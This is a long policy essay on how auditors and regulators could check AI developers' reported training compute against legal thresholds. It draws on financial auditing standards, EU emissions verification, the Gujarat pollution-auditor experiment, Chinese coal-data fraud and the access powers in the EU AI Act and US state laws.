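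Auditors also set a lower working limit, called performance materiality, so that the small errors they miss are unlikely to add up to more than the material amount. For the example run, the auditor might choose half that amount, or 4×10^23 FLOP. The two small mistakes that together put the run over the threshold were reporting 35% utilization instead of 37%, which left out about 5.3×10^23 FLOP, and forgetting the fine-tuning, which left out about 3.9×10^23. An auditor looking only for single errors of 8×10^23 could miss both.

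With the lower limit, the auditor would catch the utilization error but could still miss the fine-tuning. The FRC's standard also requires auditors to revise materiality when they learn something that would have changed it. After the auditor corrects utilization, the total is 9.73×10^24 FLOP, and an error of only 2.7×10^23 FLOP is material. The auditor has to search again with an even lower limit, and the fine-tuning is large enough to detect at that limit.

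### Weighing the evidence

American and British standards rank evidence in similar ways. Records from an independent, knowledgeable outsider are better than the company's own, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence that comes through someone else. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2025) warns that an independent source may still be unreliable if it isn't knowledgeable. An independent cloud provider that never measured utilization can confirm the chip-hours, but its view that a 35% rate sounds reasonable adds almost nothing.

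For the example run, the best evidence is a segment of training that the auditor re-runs, followed by a statement that the provider sends directly to the auditor. A bill that the developer downloads and forwards is weaker. The PCAOB tells auditors to find out how the company received and stored such a file, and to test either whether anyone changed it or the controls that should prevent changes. For the developer's own job log, auditors must test accuracy and completeness, or the controls over both. An engineer's explanation ranks last, since the PCAOB doesn't accept answers from company staff as sufficient evidence on their own. Collecting more of the same evidence, such as a second year of job logs, can't make up for doubts about what the auditor already has.

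Confirmations are the outside evidence auditors know best. The PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025, requires the auditor to choose what to confirm, send the request and receive the reply directly. A reply may have been tampered with if it comes from an unexpected address or lacks a signature or a copy of the original request.

If an auditor asks a cloud provider to confirm that the example developer rented 4,096 H100s for 75 days, the provider could truthfully agree even if it had also rented the developer a second cluster. The auditor could instead send a blank form asking the provider to list everything that the developer and its affiliates rented that year. Blank forms may give more reliable evidence but get fewer replies because they take more work to fill in. The blank form is the better choice for a compute audit, where the main worry is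 what the developer left out.

The nearest parallel to counting chips is a stock count, in which auditors watch a company's staff count the goods in its warehouse. The FRC notes that inspecting an asset can show that it exists but not necessarily who has rights to it. Watching a process gives evidence only about that moment, and people may behave differently when someone is watching. An auditor who counts 4,096 working chips in December learns little about how they were used in June. A developer that knew about the visit could pause a hidden job until the auditor left.

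### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors of accounts aim for reasonable assurance, which Laudato describes in *Specific considerations* as high but not absolute. They then give a positive opinion that the accounts are right in all material respects. In a limited-assurance engagement, they do less work, mostly asking questions and comparing figures, and report only that they found nothing to suggest a material error.

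The same evidence can support different levels of assurance for different thresholds. The example run's bill alone would give reasonable assurance that the run stayed below California's and New York's 10^26 threshold. For the EU threshold, the bill, a chip count and the two matching formulas would support limited assurance at best, because none of them can rule out 40% utilization. Reasonable assurance would require step times, re-run segments and a search for missing stages. Even then, the opinion would cover only the declared model.

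### Searching for what the books leave out

Auditors of company profits mostly look for overstatement. Under US standards, they should presume a risk of fraud in how a company records its revenue, and check cash and money owed by customers with outside sources, because managers have reasons to report income and assets that don't exist. A developer near a compute threshold has a reason to understate its compute. The closest parallel is a company's liabilities, since leaving out debts makes a company look healthier.

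Testing the liabilities recorded in a company's ledger doesn't help an auditor find missing ones. The FRC makes this point about accounts payable, the money owed to suppliers. To test for understatement, the auditor has to start from other records, such as later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements, and check whether each debt appears in the ledger. Auditors call this the search for unrecorded liabilities.

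McGraw Hill's textbook chapter *Auditing the Purchasing Process* describes the usual steps for finding unrecorded debts. The auditor asks managers how they identify such debts, then examines large payments made shortly after year-end to see whether any belonged to the year under audit. Next, the auditor looks for purchase orders, delivery records and invoices that don't match anything in the books. The auditor may also write to suppliers whose recorded balance is small or zero, because omitting a debt would make a large balance look small.

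*Concealed Liabilities and Expenses*, a US Defense Department fraud scenario, shows how auditors look for unrecorded transactions. Auditors at a defense agency notice that some invoices are missing from the ledger, and managers can't explain why. Employees say that managers told them to leave the transactions out. When the auditors compare invoices, delivery records and payments, they find that 85 of 120 transactions were never recorded. The scenario's main lesson is that the easiest way to conceal a debt is to leave it unrecorded, and the same is true of a training job.

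| Search for unrecorded liabilities | Equivalent for compute |
|---|---|
| Payments after the year ends | Payments to cloud, data center and power companies during the run and for months after the model's release |
| Unpaid or unmatched invoices | Compute invoices with no matching jobs in the log |
| Statements from suppliers, including those with zero balances | Statements from every likely provider, including those the developer says it didn't use |
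| Deliveries with no matching invoice | Delivered chips missing from the inventory; checkpoints that no logged job produced |

The reinforcement learning that took the example developer's model over the EU threshold would have cost about $4 million. An auditor who started from the log might miss the job if it was listed under another team's name, but one who started from the payment would ask what it was for.

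The auditor also needs to know how small a payment to trace. At full speed, performing the material amount of 8×10^23 FLOP would take about 225,000 H100-hours and cost $450,000, or half that with 8-bit arithmetic. An auditor who examined only payments above $1 million could therefore miss a material error, whether it came from one payment or from several smaller ones combined.

An unreported debt tends to come to light because the creditor wants the money. With unreported compute, there is often nobody waiting to be paid, because the developer may own the chips, or a partner may provide capacity free of charge or in exchange for shares. In these cases, the auditor would have to start from electricity records and chip makers' sales records, which show that chips were running or available but not which model they trained.

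### Where the comparison breaks down

Companies record every transaction in at least two accounts. A payment to a cloud company reduces cash and increases expenses, and auditors can check the cash against the bank's records. A job log records each job only once. The closest equivalent to a balance is an account of all the developer's chip-hours, but the developer can always make the total match capacity by labeling leftover hours "idle".

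Financial auditors also test accounts against a standard that the company didn't write. For compute, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published guidelines in 2024 that Casper and colleagues described as the only openly available set they knew of. The guidelines recommend excluding recomputed operations and discarded branches. Casper and colleagues object that this would let developers omit much of their work. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines settle some questions about what to count for the EU, but a company that also operates in California may need two totals for the same model. An auditor would have to state which rules each total follows.

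Casper and colleagues accept estimates, which they compare with the "fair value" that accountants assign to assets without a clear market price, but they want developers to justify each estimate and exemption in an itemized report. An auditor could then test each line separately, which is much easier than testing one total.

They also propose a separate threshold for development cost. A developer may not know how much compute a supplier used to answer its queries, but it knows what it paid, and ordinary accountants can check that. Auditors could apply a cost threshold using their existing skills, although human-written data can make a project expensive without adding any compute.

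Casper and colleagues want regulators to update thresholds and counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months, because the technology changes quickly. Frequent changes would make auditing harder. If the Commission decided next year to include recomputed operations, the example run's total could rise by a third even though the developer had done nothing new. Companies that change an accounting method usually restate earlier years so readers can compare results across years, and a compute standard would need a similar rule.

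Accounting firms could hire machine learning engineers, as they already hire specialists to value property or insurance claims. The auditors would still have to examine the engineers' data, assumptions and methods. Most people who know how to measure utilization on a large cluster work for AI companies or their suppliers, so independent ones would be hard to find.

### How often audits fall short

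Regulators inspect a selection of audits each year and publish the results. A serious finding in a US inspection means the firm didn't have enough evidence for its opinion, not that the accounts were wrong. In its 2025 inspections, the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, made such findings in 8% of the audits it examined at the "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023 (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). The rates at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were 34% and 33%. The PCAOB chooses most of the audits by risk, so the rates across all audits are probably lower.

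The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions the improvement. Continuing the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14 to 17%, and the post estimates the odds that chance explains the one-year fall at 1 in 14,000. It suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that the regulator may have become more lenient, since the Securities and Exchange Commission has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. However, the Big Four's rate was also low in 2020, at 12%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). EY attributes the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

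Results elsewhere haven't improved in the same way. IFIAR's *2025 Annual Survey of Inspection Findings* (2026), which covers regulators in 52 jurisdictions, found significant deficiencies in 35% of the inspected audits by the six largest audit networks. *Global Audit Regulators Report Slight Rise in Inspection Findings in 2025 Survey* (Ho, 2026) reports that the rate fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022 and has risen since.

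At both BDO and Grant Thornton, the most common audit deficiencies were in testing estimates and in testing the data or reports that the auditors relied on. A compute figure is an estimate that a company calculates from its own reports, so checking one would involve both of the tasks these firms most often get wrong. Compute auditors would also lack the firms' decades of practice.

Confirmations can also fail. Wirecard, a German payments company, reported about €1.9 billion of cash in accounts that trustees supposedly held for it at two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 the banks said that the accounts didn't exist and that the documents confirming them were false, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within days. EY had approved its financial statements for years, relying partly on confirmations from a trustee instead of going to the banks. A compute reseller could similarly mislead an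 auditor by saying that a cluster was idle or that another customer had used it. The auditor would need to ask the company that operates the machines.

Germany responded in 2021 with a law that makes listed companies change auditors at least every ten years, increases auditors' liability and gives the financial regulator more power to investigate accounts. In the United States, the PCAOB rewrote its confirmation standard in 2023, citing repeated inspection findings and enforcement cases (Federal Register, 2023). US auditors must now confirm cash with an outside source or look at the source's records themselves. For compute, the equivalent would be logging in to the cloud provider's billing system instead of accepting a copy of the bill.

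### Assurance levels for AI companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, and more than 30 colleagues proposed a system of independent audits for leading AI companies. The audits would cover safety and security across each company, including how it uses its computing hardware. Auditors would use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers could rely on the result.

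| Level | Evidence about compute | Can it detect undeclared runs? | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Mostly the company's own statements | No | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Samples of training logs, compute allocation records | No | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Detailed logs and compute accounting with cryptographic records | Major ones | Several million dollars a year |
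| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Even fairly small ones | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. An audit at either level would leave the completeness question open, because auditors would still assume that the company wasn't actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-3 as very difficult, though they thought it might be ready in early 2027 with large investments, and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing. They add that a very skeptical party wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

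The cost of an AAL-3 audit would be hard to justify for a company like the example developer, whose run cost about $15 million, because the audit could cost a fifth of that every year. Most of the money would go to work unrelated to FLOP, such as testing dangerous capabilities and interviewing staff. An auditor asked only to check the compute figure could use AAL-3's stronger methods on one model, re-running segments and tracing payments, and leave out the rest. This would be much cheaper, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about the one model it examines and still mislead people about the company.

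One proposal is for private firms to do the auditing, because governments struggle to build up the expertise, while public authorities accredit the firms and punish negligence. Accounting already divides the work this way, and the dispute over the PCAOB's results exposes a weakness in it. If a government cuts the overseer's budget or replaces its board, outsiders can't tell whether fewer findings mean better audits or weaker inspections. An AI overseer would face the same doubt from its first year, because it would have no earlier results for comparison.

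Auditor independence is another difficulty. AVERI, the institute that Brundage launched alongside the paper, had raised $7.5 million, including donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage sees these donors as insiders who want more accountability. Their support doesn't show that the companies influence the institute, but an auditor that relied on such donations would have to disclose them. Accounting has the same problem on a larger scale, because companies pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues blame failures such as Enron and Wirecard on auditors' dependence on a few large clients. From AAL-3 upward, they would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. Researchers have tested this arrangement on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

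## How greenhouse gas reports are checked

Environmental regulators also have to check physical quantities that companies measure themselves. Under the EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, power plants, factories and airlines must give up one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. They report their own emissions, and because allowances cost money, they have a reason to report too little.

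### Monitoring plans and fuel calculations

The European Union's monitoring rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018). Each operator's national authority must approve its monitoring plan, which describes every emission source, instrument and formula and comes with evidence of accuracy. Significant changes, such as a new calculation method, also need approval. An AI developer, by contrast, can choose its own method and can work out beforehand which one gives the lowest total.

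Operators can calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn:

emissions = energy in the fuel × emission factor × oxidation factor

The emission factor is the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy, and the oxidation factor is the share of the carbon that burns. Generating the example run's electricity on site would take about 32 GWh of gas, or 115 terajoules. The standard emission factor for natural gas is 56.1 tonnes per terajoule, so if all the carbon burned, the generator would emit about 6,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The operator can take the amount of fuel from the supplier's invoices, provided the two companies are independent.

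The alternative is to measure the gas in the smokestack continuously and multiply its concentration by the flow for each hour. The law usually requires an operator that measures carbon dioxide this way to also calculate it from fuel, so that the two figures can be checked against each other.

Each part of this system has a rough equivalent for compute:

| Emissions | Compute | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
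| Fuel bought | Chip-hours billed | Unburned fuel stays in the tank, where an auditor can measure it; unused chip-hours leave nothing behind |
| Emission factor | FLOP per chip-hour (peak speed × utilization) | Standard factors for the main types of coal differ by about 7%; utilization in large runs is typically anywhere from 30 to 50% |
| Stack monitor | Power meter or on-chip counter | A power meter doesn't measure operations, and trustworthy counters don't exist yet |

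The oxidation factor also resembles utilization, since both are the share of a theoretical maximum that a process reaches. Nearly all the carbon in gas burns, so an operator that assumes 100% oxidation overstates its emissions only slightly. Assuming 100% utilization for the example run would give its capacity ceiling, which is 2.9 times the reported figure.

### Accuracy tiers and conservative estimates

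The rules rank measurements in tiers. For most fuels, the uncertainty in the amount burned can be at most 7.5% in tier 1, 5% in tier 2, 2.5% in tier 3 and 1.5% in tier 4. Sites emitting more than 50,000 tonnes a year generally have to use the highest tier unless it is technically impossible or too expensive.

An operator can reject an improvement in accuracy as too expensive only if it would cost more than its value. The authority calculates that value by multiplying the improvement by the site's annual emissions and by €80 a tonne. For a plant emitting a million tonnes a year, reducing uncertainty from 2.5% to 1.5% would be worth €800,000 a year. A compute regulator couldn't do the same calculation because a FLOP has no price.

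Operators that can't use the standard methods still have to keep the uncertainty in a site's total emissions within 7.5%, or 2.5% for the largest sites. The Commission allows a 30% margin for training compute, four times the 7.5% limit.

When data are missing, the operator must substitute an estimate that won't be too low. For a missing hour of stack readings, it uses the average concentration plus twice the standard deviation. Under the same rule, if the example run's utilization averaged 35% with a standard deviation of three percentage points, each missing hour would count as 41%. The developer would have to lose about half its readings for this rule to put the run over the EU threshold.

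A stricter rule applies to carbon dioxide leaking from underground storage, which is hard to measure. If the uncertainty is above 7.5%, the operator has to add the excess to its figure. With the Commission's 30% margin, the example developer would have to report:

9.2×10^24 × (1 + 0.30 − 0.075) ≈ 1.13×10^25 FLOP

That is over the EU threshold. To stay under it, the developer would have to reduce its uncertainty to about 16%. Such a rule would give developers near the threshold a reason to measure utilization properly. Under the present guidelines, they can benefit from not knowing it.

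### A monitoring plan for the example run

A compute monitoring plan could use similar tiers. The uncertainties below are invented, and the reported figures include the surcharge for uncertainty above 7.5%.

| Tier | Method | Uncertainty | Reported figure, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Billed chip-hours at full speed | None; this is an upper limit | 2.6×10^25 |
| 2 | Billed chip-hours × utilization estimated from chip readings | 25% | 1.08×10^25 |
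| 3 | Logged training steps × operations per step, with re-run segments | 5% | 9.2×10^24 |
| 4 | Operations counted on the chips | 2% | 9.2×10^24, or up to 1.2×10^25 if recomputed operations count |

Emissions rules define uncertainty as the range that contains 95% of the likely values. Given the errors in the V100 tests, an uncertainty of 25% for tier 2 may therefore be optimistic.

In emissions trading, the largest emitters have to use the most accurate methods. For compute, the required tier should depend on how close the figure is to a threshold. A developer whose figure is far from any threshold could use tier 1, which needs only a bill, but the example developer would have to use tier 3.

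The plan for the example run would list the provider's bill and the training log as the main records. It would specify which operations count, how often to save checkpoints, and which segments an auditor could ask to re-run. The developer would have to agree to the plan before training.

An emissions operator also has to update its plan when a new activity or fuel causes emissions that the plan doesn't cover. Under the same rule, the example developer would have had to add its reinforcement learning stage, which took the model over the EU threshold, to its plan. It could still have hidden the stage, but it couldn't have said that its original report was never meant to include the stage.

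### Verifiers and penalties

An independent verifier has to check each annual emissions report before the operator submits it, normally by 31 March. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), the verifier traces figures back to their original records, compares them with outside data and recalculates them. The verifier also has to visit the site the first time it verifies an operator's report, and at least once every three years after that.

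The verifier has to reach reasonable assurance that the report contains no material error. For sites emitting up to 500,000 tonnes a year, an error is material if it exceeds 5% of the reported total, and for larger sites the limit is 2%. The verifier can also treat a smaller error as material because of its nature. Operators are supposed to correct every error the verifier finds, however small.

These limits come on top of the permitted measurement uncertainty. Under the same rules, a compute audit could miss an undercount of nearly 10%, with 5% from tier 3 uncertainty and just under 5% from undetected error. That is more than the 9% that separates the example run from the EU threshold. With a 2% limit on errors, the total would be about 7%, which is less than that gap.

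A national accreditation body approves the firms that verify reports. A firm can't verify a report if it helped write the monitoring plan, and a lead auditor who has checked the same site for five years in a row can't check it for the next three. Another qualified person reviews the work before the firm issues its opinion.

If an operator submits no verified report, the authority makes its own conservative estimate. If the same rule applied to training compute, an estimate for the example run using the Commission's illustrative 50% utilization would be 1.3×10^25 FLOP. The developer would then have to produce better evidence or accept the duties that come with crossing the threshold.

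A company that doesn't surrender enough allowances pays €100 for each missing tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the allowances. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case involving the sugar producer Nordzucker, that this penalty doesn't apply if a company surrendered enough allowances to match its verified report and the authority later found that the report was too low. Each member state has to set its own penalties for such cases. A compute law would need a penalty for the false figure itself, because a developer that under-reports its compute may never appear to have missed a required notice.

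### The Gujarat experiment

The EU's independence rules leave one conflict of interest in place, because operators hire and pay their own verifiers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on how much this matters, from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to have auditors measure their pollution and send the results to the state regulator, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

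The researchers randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to a different system, which assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers returned to a sample of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

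The changes were made together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. This matters for compute because some of the changes would be easier to copy than others. A regulator could charge developers a fee and pay auditors from it, but assigning auditors at random is harder when there are few qualified firms.

Repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy for training compute. An engineer can take another reading from a smokestack a few weeks later, but a training run happens only once. Duflo and colleagues could catch dishonest auditors because the plants were still running. A compute regulator would depend on checkpoints the developer had saved.

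### Falsified coal data in China

China opened its national carbon market in July 2021, starting with power companies. Late that year, the environment ministry investigated the accuracy of emissions reports, and in March 2022 it published cases against four consulting and testing firms. S&P Global reported that the cases ranged from incompetence to active falsification. The charges included forging test reports and faking coal samples, according to the South China Morning Post.

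China Daily reported that one of the firms changed the recorded dates on which it had received and tested samples, and that another issued monthly test reports for companies that hadn't sent samples every month. At a third, SinoCarbon Innovation & Investment, the newspaper said, employees signed verification reports they hadn't worked on, and the company ignored false test reports and obvious arithmetic mistakes.

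The falsification centered on the carbon content of coal, which plays the same role as utilization in a compute figure. A buyer can weigh coal but has to test samples to learn its carbon content. Power companies that didn't test had to use a default value, originally 33.56 tonnes of carbon per terajoule. The EU's standard factor for ordinary bituminous coal is equivalent to 25.8, so the Chinese default was about 30% higher. A company that could produce a test report, real or forged, could cut its reported emissions by almost a quarter.

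The ministry later lowered the default to 30.85. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, described the old value as "extremely high" and noted that companies could still tamper with samples during collection and preparation. A conservative default encourages honest companies to measure, but it also rewards dishonest ones for inventing measurements. If a regulator assumed 50% utilization for developers that hadn't measured it, the example run's total would rise by 43%, a stronger incentive than the coal default ever gave. The regulator would therefore need a way to test claimed utilization before setting a high default.

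China has since tightened both its paperwork requirements and its penalties. Guidelines that Xue described in the South China Morning Post specify how to verify coal consumption, carbon content and heating value. Power companies must also upload supporting records within 40 days of the end of each month. *关于2024年1—2月纳入全国碳市场发电行业月度信息化存证情况的通报*, a notice from Chongqing's environment bureau (重庆市生态环境局), covers 32 power companies in early 2024. District officials who checked the forms found one problem, while the city's technical reviewers found 75 at 19 of the companies, mostly missing records or records that didn't support the reported data.

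Those paperwork failures do not prove fraud, but the two checks differed strikingly. A regulator that only checked whether a compute notice was complete would be in the same position as the district officials.

China's maximum fine for failing to surrender allowances used to be 30,000 yuan, or about $4,000. Since May 2024, companies have had to pay five to ten times the market price of the missing allowances. Dialogue Earth's *China issues huge carbon market fine* reports that a company in Ningxia was fined 424 million yuan, about $59 million, for not covering its 2023 emissions.

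A country can also change what it counts. China aimed to cut its carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of economic output, by 18% between 2020 and 2025. Under the old definition the cut was 12.4%, but in March 2026 the government reported 17.7%. Myllyvirta attributes the difference to a change in which emissions the measure covers (*China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*). EU operators must use the same method every year unless the authority approves a change, and a compute regulator could require that too.

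### Methane measured from the air

Unlike training compute, emissions can be measured without the company's help. Oil and gas companies leak methane, a strong greenhouse gas, and the US government has estimated the leaks for its inventory largely by multiplying counts of equipment by standard leak rates. In 2018 Alvarez and colleagues combined measurements at individual sites with aircraft data and estimated that the US oil and gas industry leaked 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, about 60% more than the inventory showed.

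A larger 2024 study by Sherwin and colleagues used about a million measurements from aircraft over six US regions. They estimated that 2.95% of the gas produced in these regions escaped, roughly three times the rate in the government inventory. The rate ranged from 0.75% in one region to 9.63% in another. In most of the surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites produced more than half of the emissions from wells.

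Neither study shows that companies lied. Standard leak rates describe ordinary equipment, so they miss the few sites with severe faults. The comparison is also inexact, because the six regions don't represent the whole country and each flight records a site only briefly. But measurement uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap.

An inventory of AI chips could be wrong in the same way if it missed one large cluster. An outside survey might find the cluster but couldn't measure its compute. An aircraft can estimate a methane plume's emission rate in kilograms per hour, but a data center's heat and electricity use don't convert reliably into FLOP.

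Utilization also varies more than anything in the emissions formula. The carbon content of natural gas barely changes from month to month, so a regulator can publish one factor and use it for years. The example developer ran the same chips at 35% of peak speed in pre-training and 25% in reinforcement learning two months later. A regulator would need a separate measurement for each stage, and a factor taken from one company's run could be badly wrong for another's.

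## Auditors' access, secrecy and legal powers

The EU's emissions rules require a verifier to visit the plant. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement for training clusters, so the Commission gets most of its evidence about training compute by asking the developer. American states can request even less information from developers.

### What the Commission can demand

Article 53 of the Act requires providers to document the compute, time and energy figures listed in Prighter's *Annex XI*, a reprint of the requirements. Two other articles let the European Commission check those figures. *Article 91*, the official text on the Commission's AI Act website, lets it request the documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. For the example run, that could include the cloud bill, the training log, the settings files and a list of every compute provider the developer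 used. The request must give a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers aren't sufficient, *Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how. Access can extend to the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and anything the provider's employees can see. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off any logging of the evaluators' activity. In a compute audit, this would stop a developer from learning which checkpoints the auditors had examined.

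These powers are only partly suited to checking compute. With the weights, evaluators could count the parameters and test whether the model derives from another, but they would still need the number of training tokens. The regulation mentions hosting infrastructure but not training clusters, job logs or power meters. Its list of examples is open-ended, so the Commission might argue that it covers an engineer's access to the job scheduler. The provider could answer that the scheduler isn't part of the model. Requesting the logs under Article 91 is therefore safer, but the developer can't hand over checkpoints or meter readings it never saved.

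The fines in the European Commission's *Article 101* apply to intentional or negligent violations, including false answers and missed notices. For a developer with turnover below €500 million, fines are capped at €15 million, roughly the cost of the example run. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to respond. It has five years from the violation to act. Each formal request restarts that period, up to ten years in total, by which time many of the logs may be gone.

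The Commission can also restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. In urgent cases, it can block a release before opening formal proceedings.

### What the AI Office asked first

The European Commission says the AI Office's first choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and that the Office may use its formal powers when dialogue isn't enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and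 how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen didn't mention training compute.

That is understandable after a summer of security incidents. But Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The AI Office therefore had to know which providers those were, and this depends largely on compute figures the providers calculate themselves. A company that had wrongly placed itself below 10^25 FLOP could have received the shorter list of questions.

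The AI Office may struggle to check many such companies. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) wrote that its unit for models with systemic risk was small, and cited a recommendation for at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. (He gives a lower cap of 1% of turnover for refusing information, but Article 101 has no such cap.) He also wrote that companies outside the EU's voluntary code of practice can expect more requests, and more detailed ones, than signatories. That is a sensible way to ration attention, but whether a company signed the code doesn't show whether it is near the threshold.

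### California, New York and Washington

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute figure filed | Yes, above the threshold | No | Not among the reported contents of the filing |
| Other main filings | Documentation, on request | Safety framework, model reports, risk summaries, incident reports | Similar, plus a statement of identity and ownership |
| Access to records | Information requests and model evaluations | No dedicated inspection power in the law's official summary | Broad rulemaking and enforcement powers, which might allow more |
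| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a report with each new model, giving details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. None of these documents has to include the training compute. The Attorney General, who enforces the law, could probably use general investigative powers to ask for it.

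California's SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risks, how developers manage them and, for the larger companies, compliance with their own frameworks. A false compute figure might not break this ban, which also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* gives the maximum fine as $1 million, less than 1% of the roughly $160 million that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost at 35% utilization.

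California also lacks an obvious equivalent to the Commission's counting guidelines. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General make rules. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that the final version instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature. Singer and colleagues, in their Carnegie report on implementing the law, list which companies it should cover among the early choices that will shape the system for years. They also say that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Checking compute would help with both.

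New York will have a more conventional regulator. The state's amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives the Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking and enforcement authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must file a statement of identity and ownership before they develop or deploy a frontier model in the state. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* gives the penalty for not filing as $1,000 a day. The ownership details could help an auditor add up compute across affiliates, and the department might use its rulemaking power to ask for that total.

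The state laws reach further than the EU's in one respect. California's definition of a frontier developer doesn't depend on whether the company ever releases the model. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that the EU Act's duties depend on placing a model on the market, so a model used only for internal research may escape them. But under the Commission's guidance, providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. A company that never intends to release a model could dispute that duty, which would make an undeclared internal run hard to pursue. Even in California, most disclosures are due only when a developer deploys a model.

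The federal FRONTIER Act is still pending, and a task force under Jay Clayton is shaping the government's relationship with developers. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A company would probably need the same job logs to prepare this disclosure as to prepare a FLOP count.

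### What the evidence gives away

A rival can learn a lot from a single compute figure. Suppose it learns that the example run used 9.2×10^24 FLOP and estimates from the model's price and speed that the model has 100 billion parameters. Dividing the FLOP by 6 × 10^11, six times the parameter count, tells the rival that the developer used roughly 15.3 trillion training tokens. From the chip-hours, the rival can work out the budget, about $15 million. Combining the chip-hours with the FLOP gives the utilization, a measure of how well the developer's engineers run a cluster. The rival can also use the run's dates to guess when the next model will appear.

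Job logs are sensitive because they name datasets and abandoned experiments. Training code contains the developer's methods, and someone who steals the weights has the finished model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that even a cluster's location and capacity can be sensitive between governments, and calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff".

European law limits what officials can request. Under the Act's confidentiality rules (Future of Life Institute, *Article 78*), authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary", must protect it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar test from a 2024 German competition case, in which disclosure had to be suitable, necessary and appropriate when weighed against business secrets. A developer that reported 10^24 FLOP could fairly refuse to hand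 over its training code, because its cloud bill would be enough to check the figure. The developer of the example run would have a much weaker case for refusing.

An auditor can keep some of the evidence secret, but each way of doing this gives up some assurance:

| Arrangement | What it hides | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Bound auditor who reports only yes or no | Everything except the model's legal class | The regulator can't recheck the work or see how close the figure was |
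| On-site reading room | Copies of code and logs never leave the building | Time, the auditor's own tools, and a later second look |
| Secure hardware that runs an agreed program | All inputs, from both sides | Any protection against false or missing inputs |
| Filings that combine several runs or give only a range | Individual runs | The ability to classify one model precisely |

A yes-or-no answer is the best way to report whether training compute exceeded a legal threshold, as long as the regulator asks only once. A regulator that could keep choosing new thresholds would need only five answers to narrow a figure between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP to within about 15%, so the auditor should answer only for the thresholds in the law. The auditor should also keep working papers in a sealed file on the developer's premises, so that a second auditor can check them if someone disputes the result.

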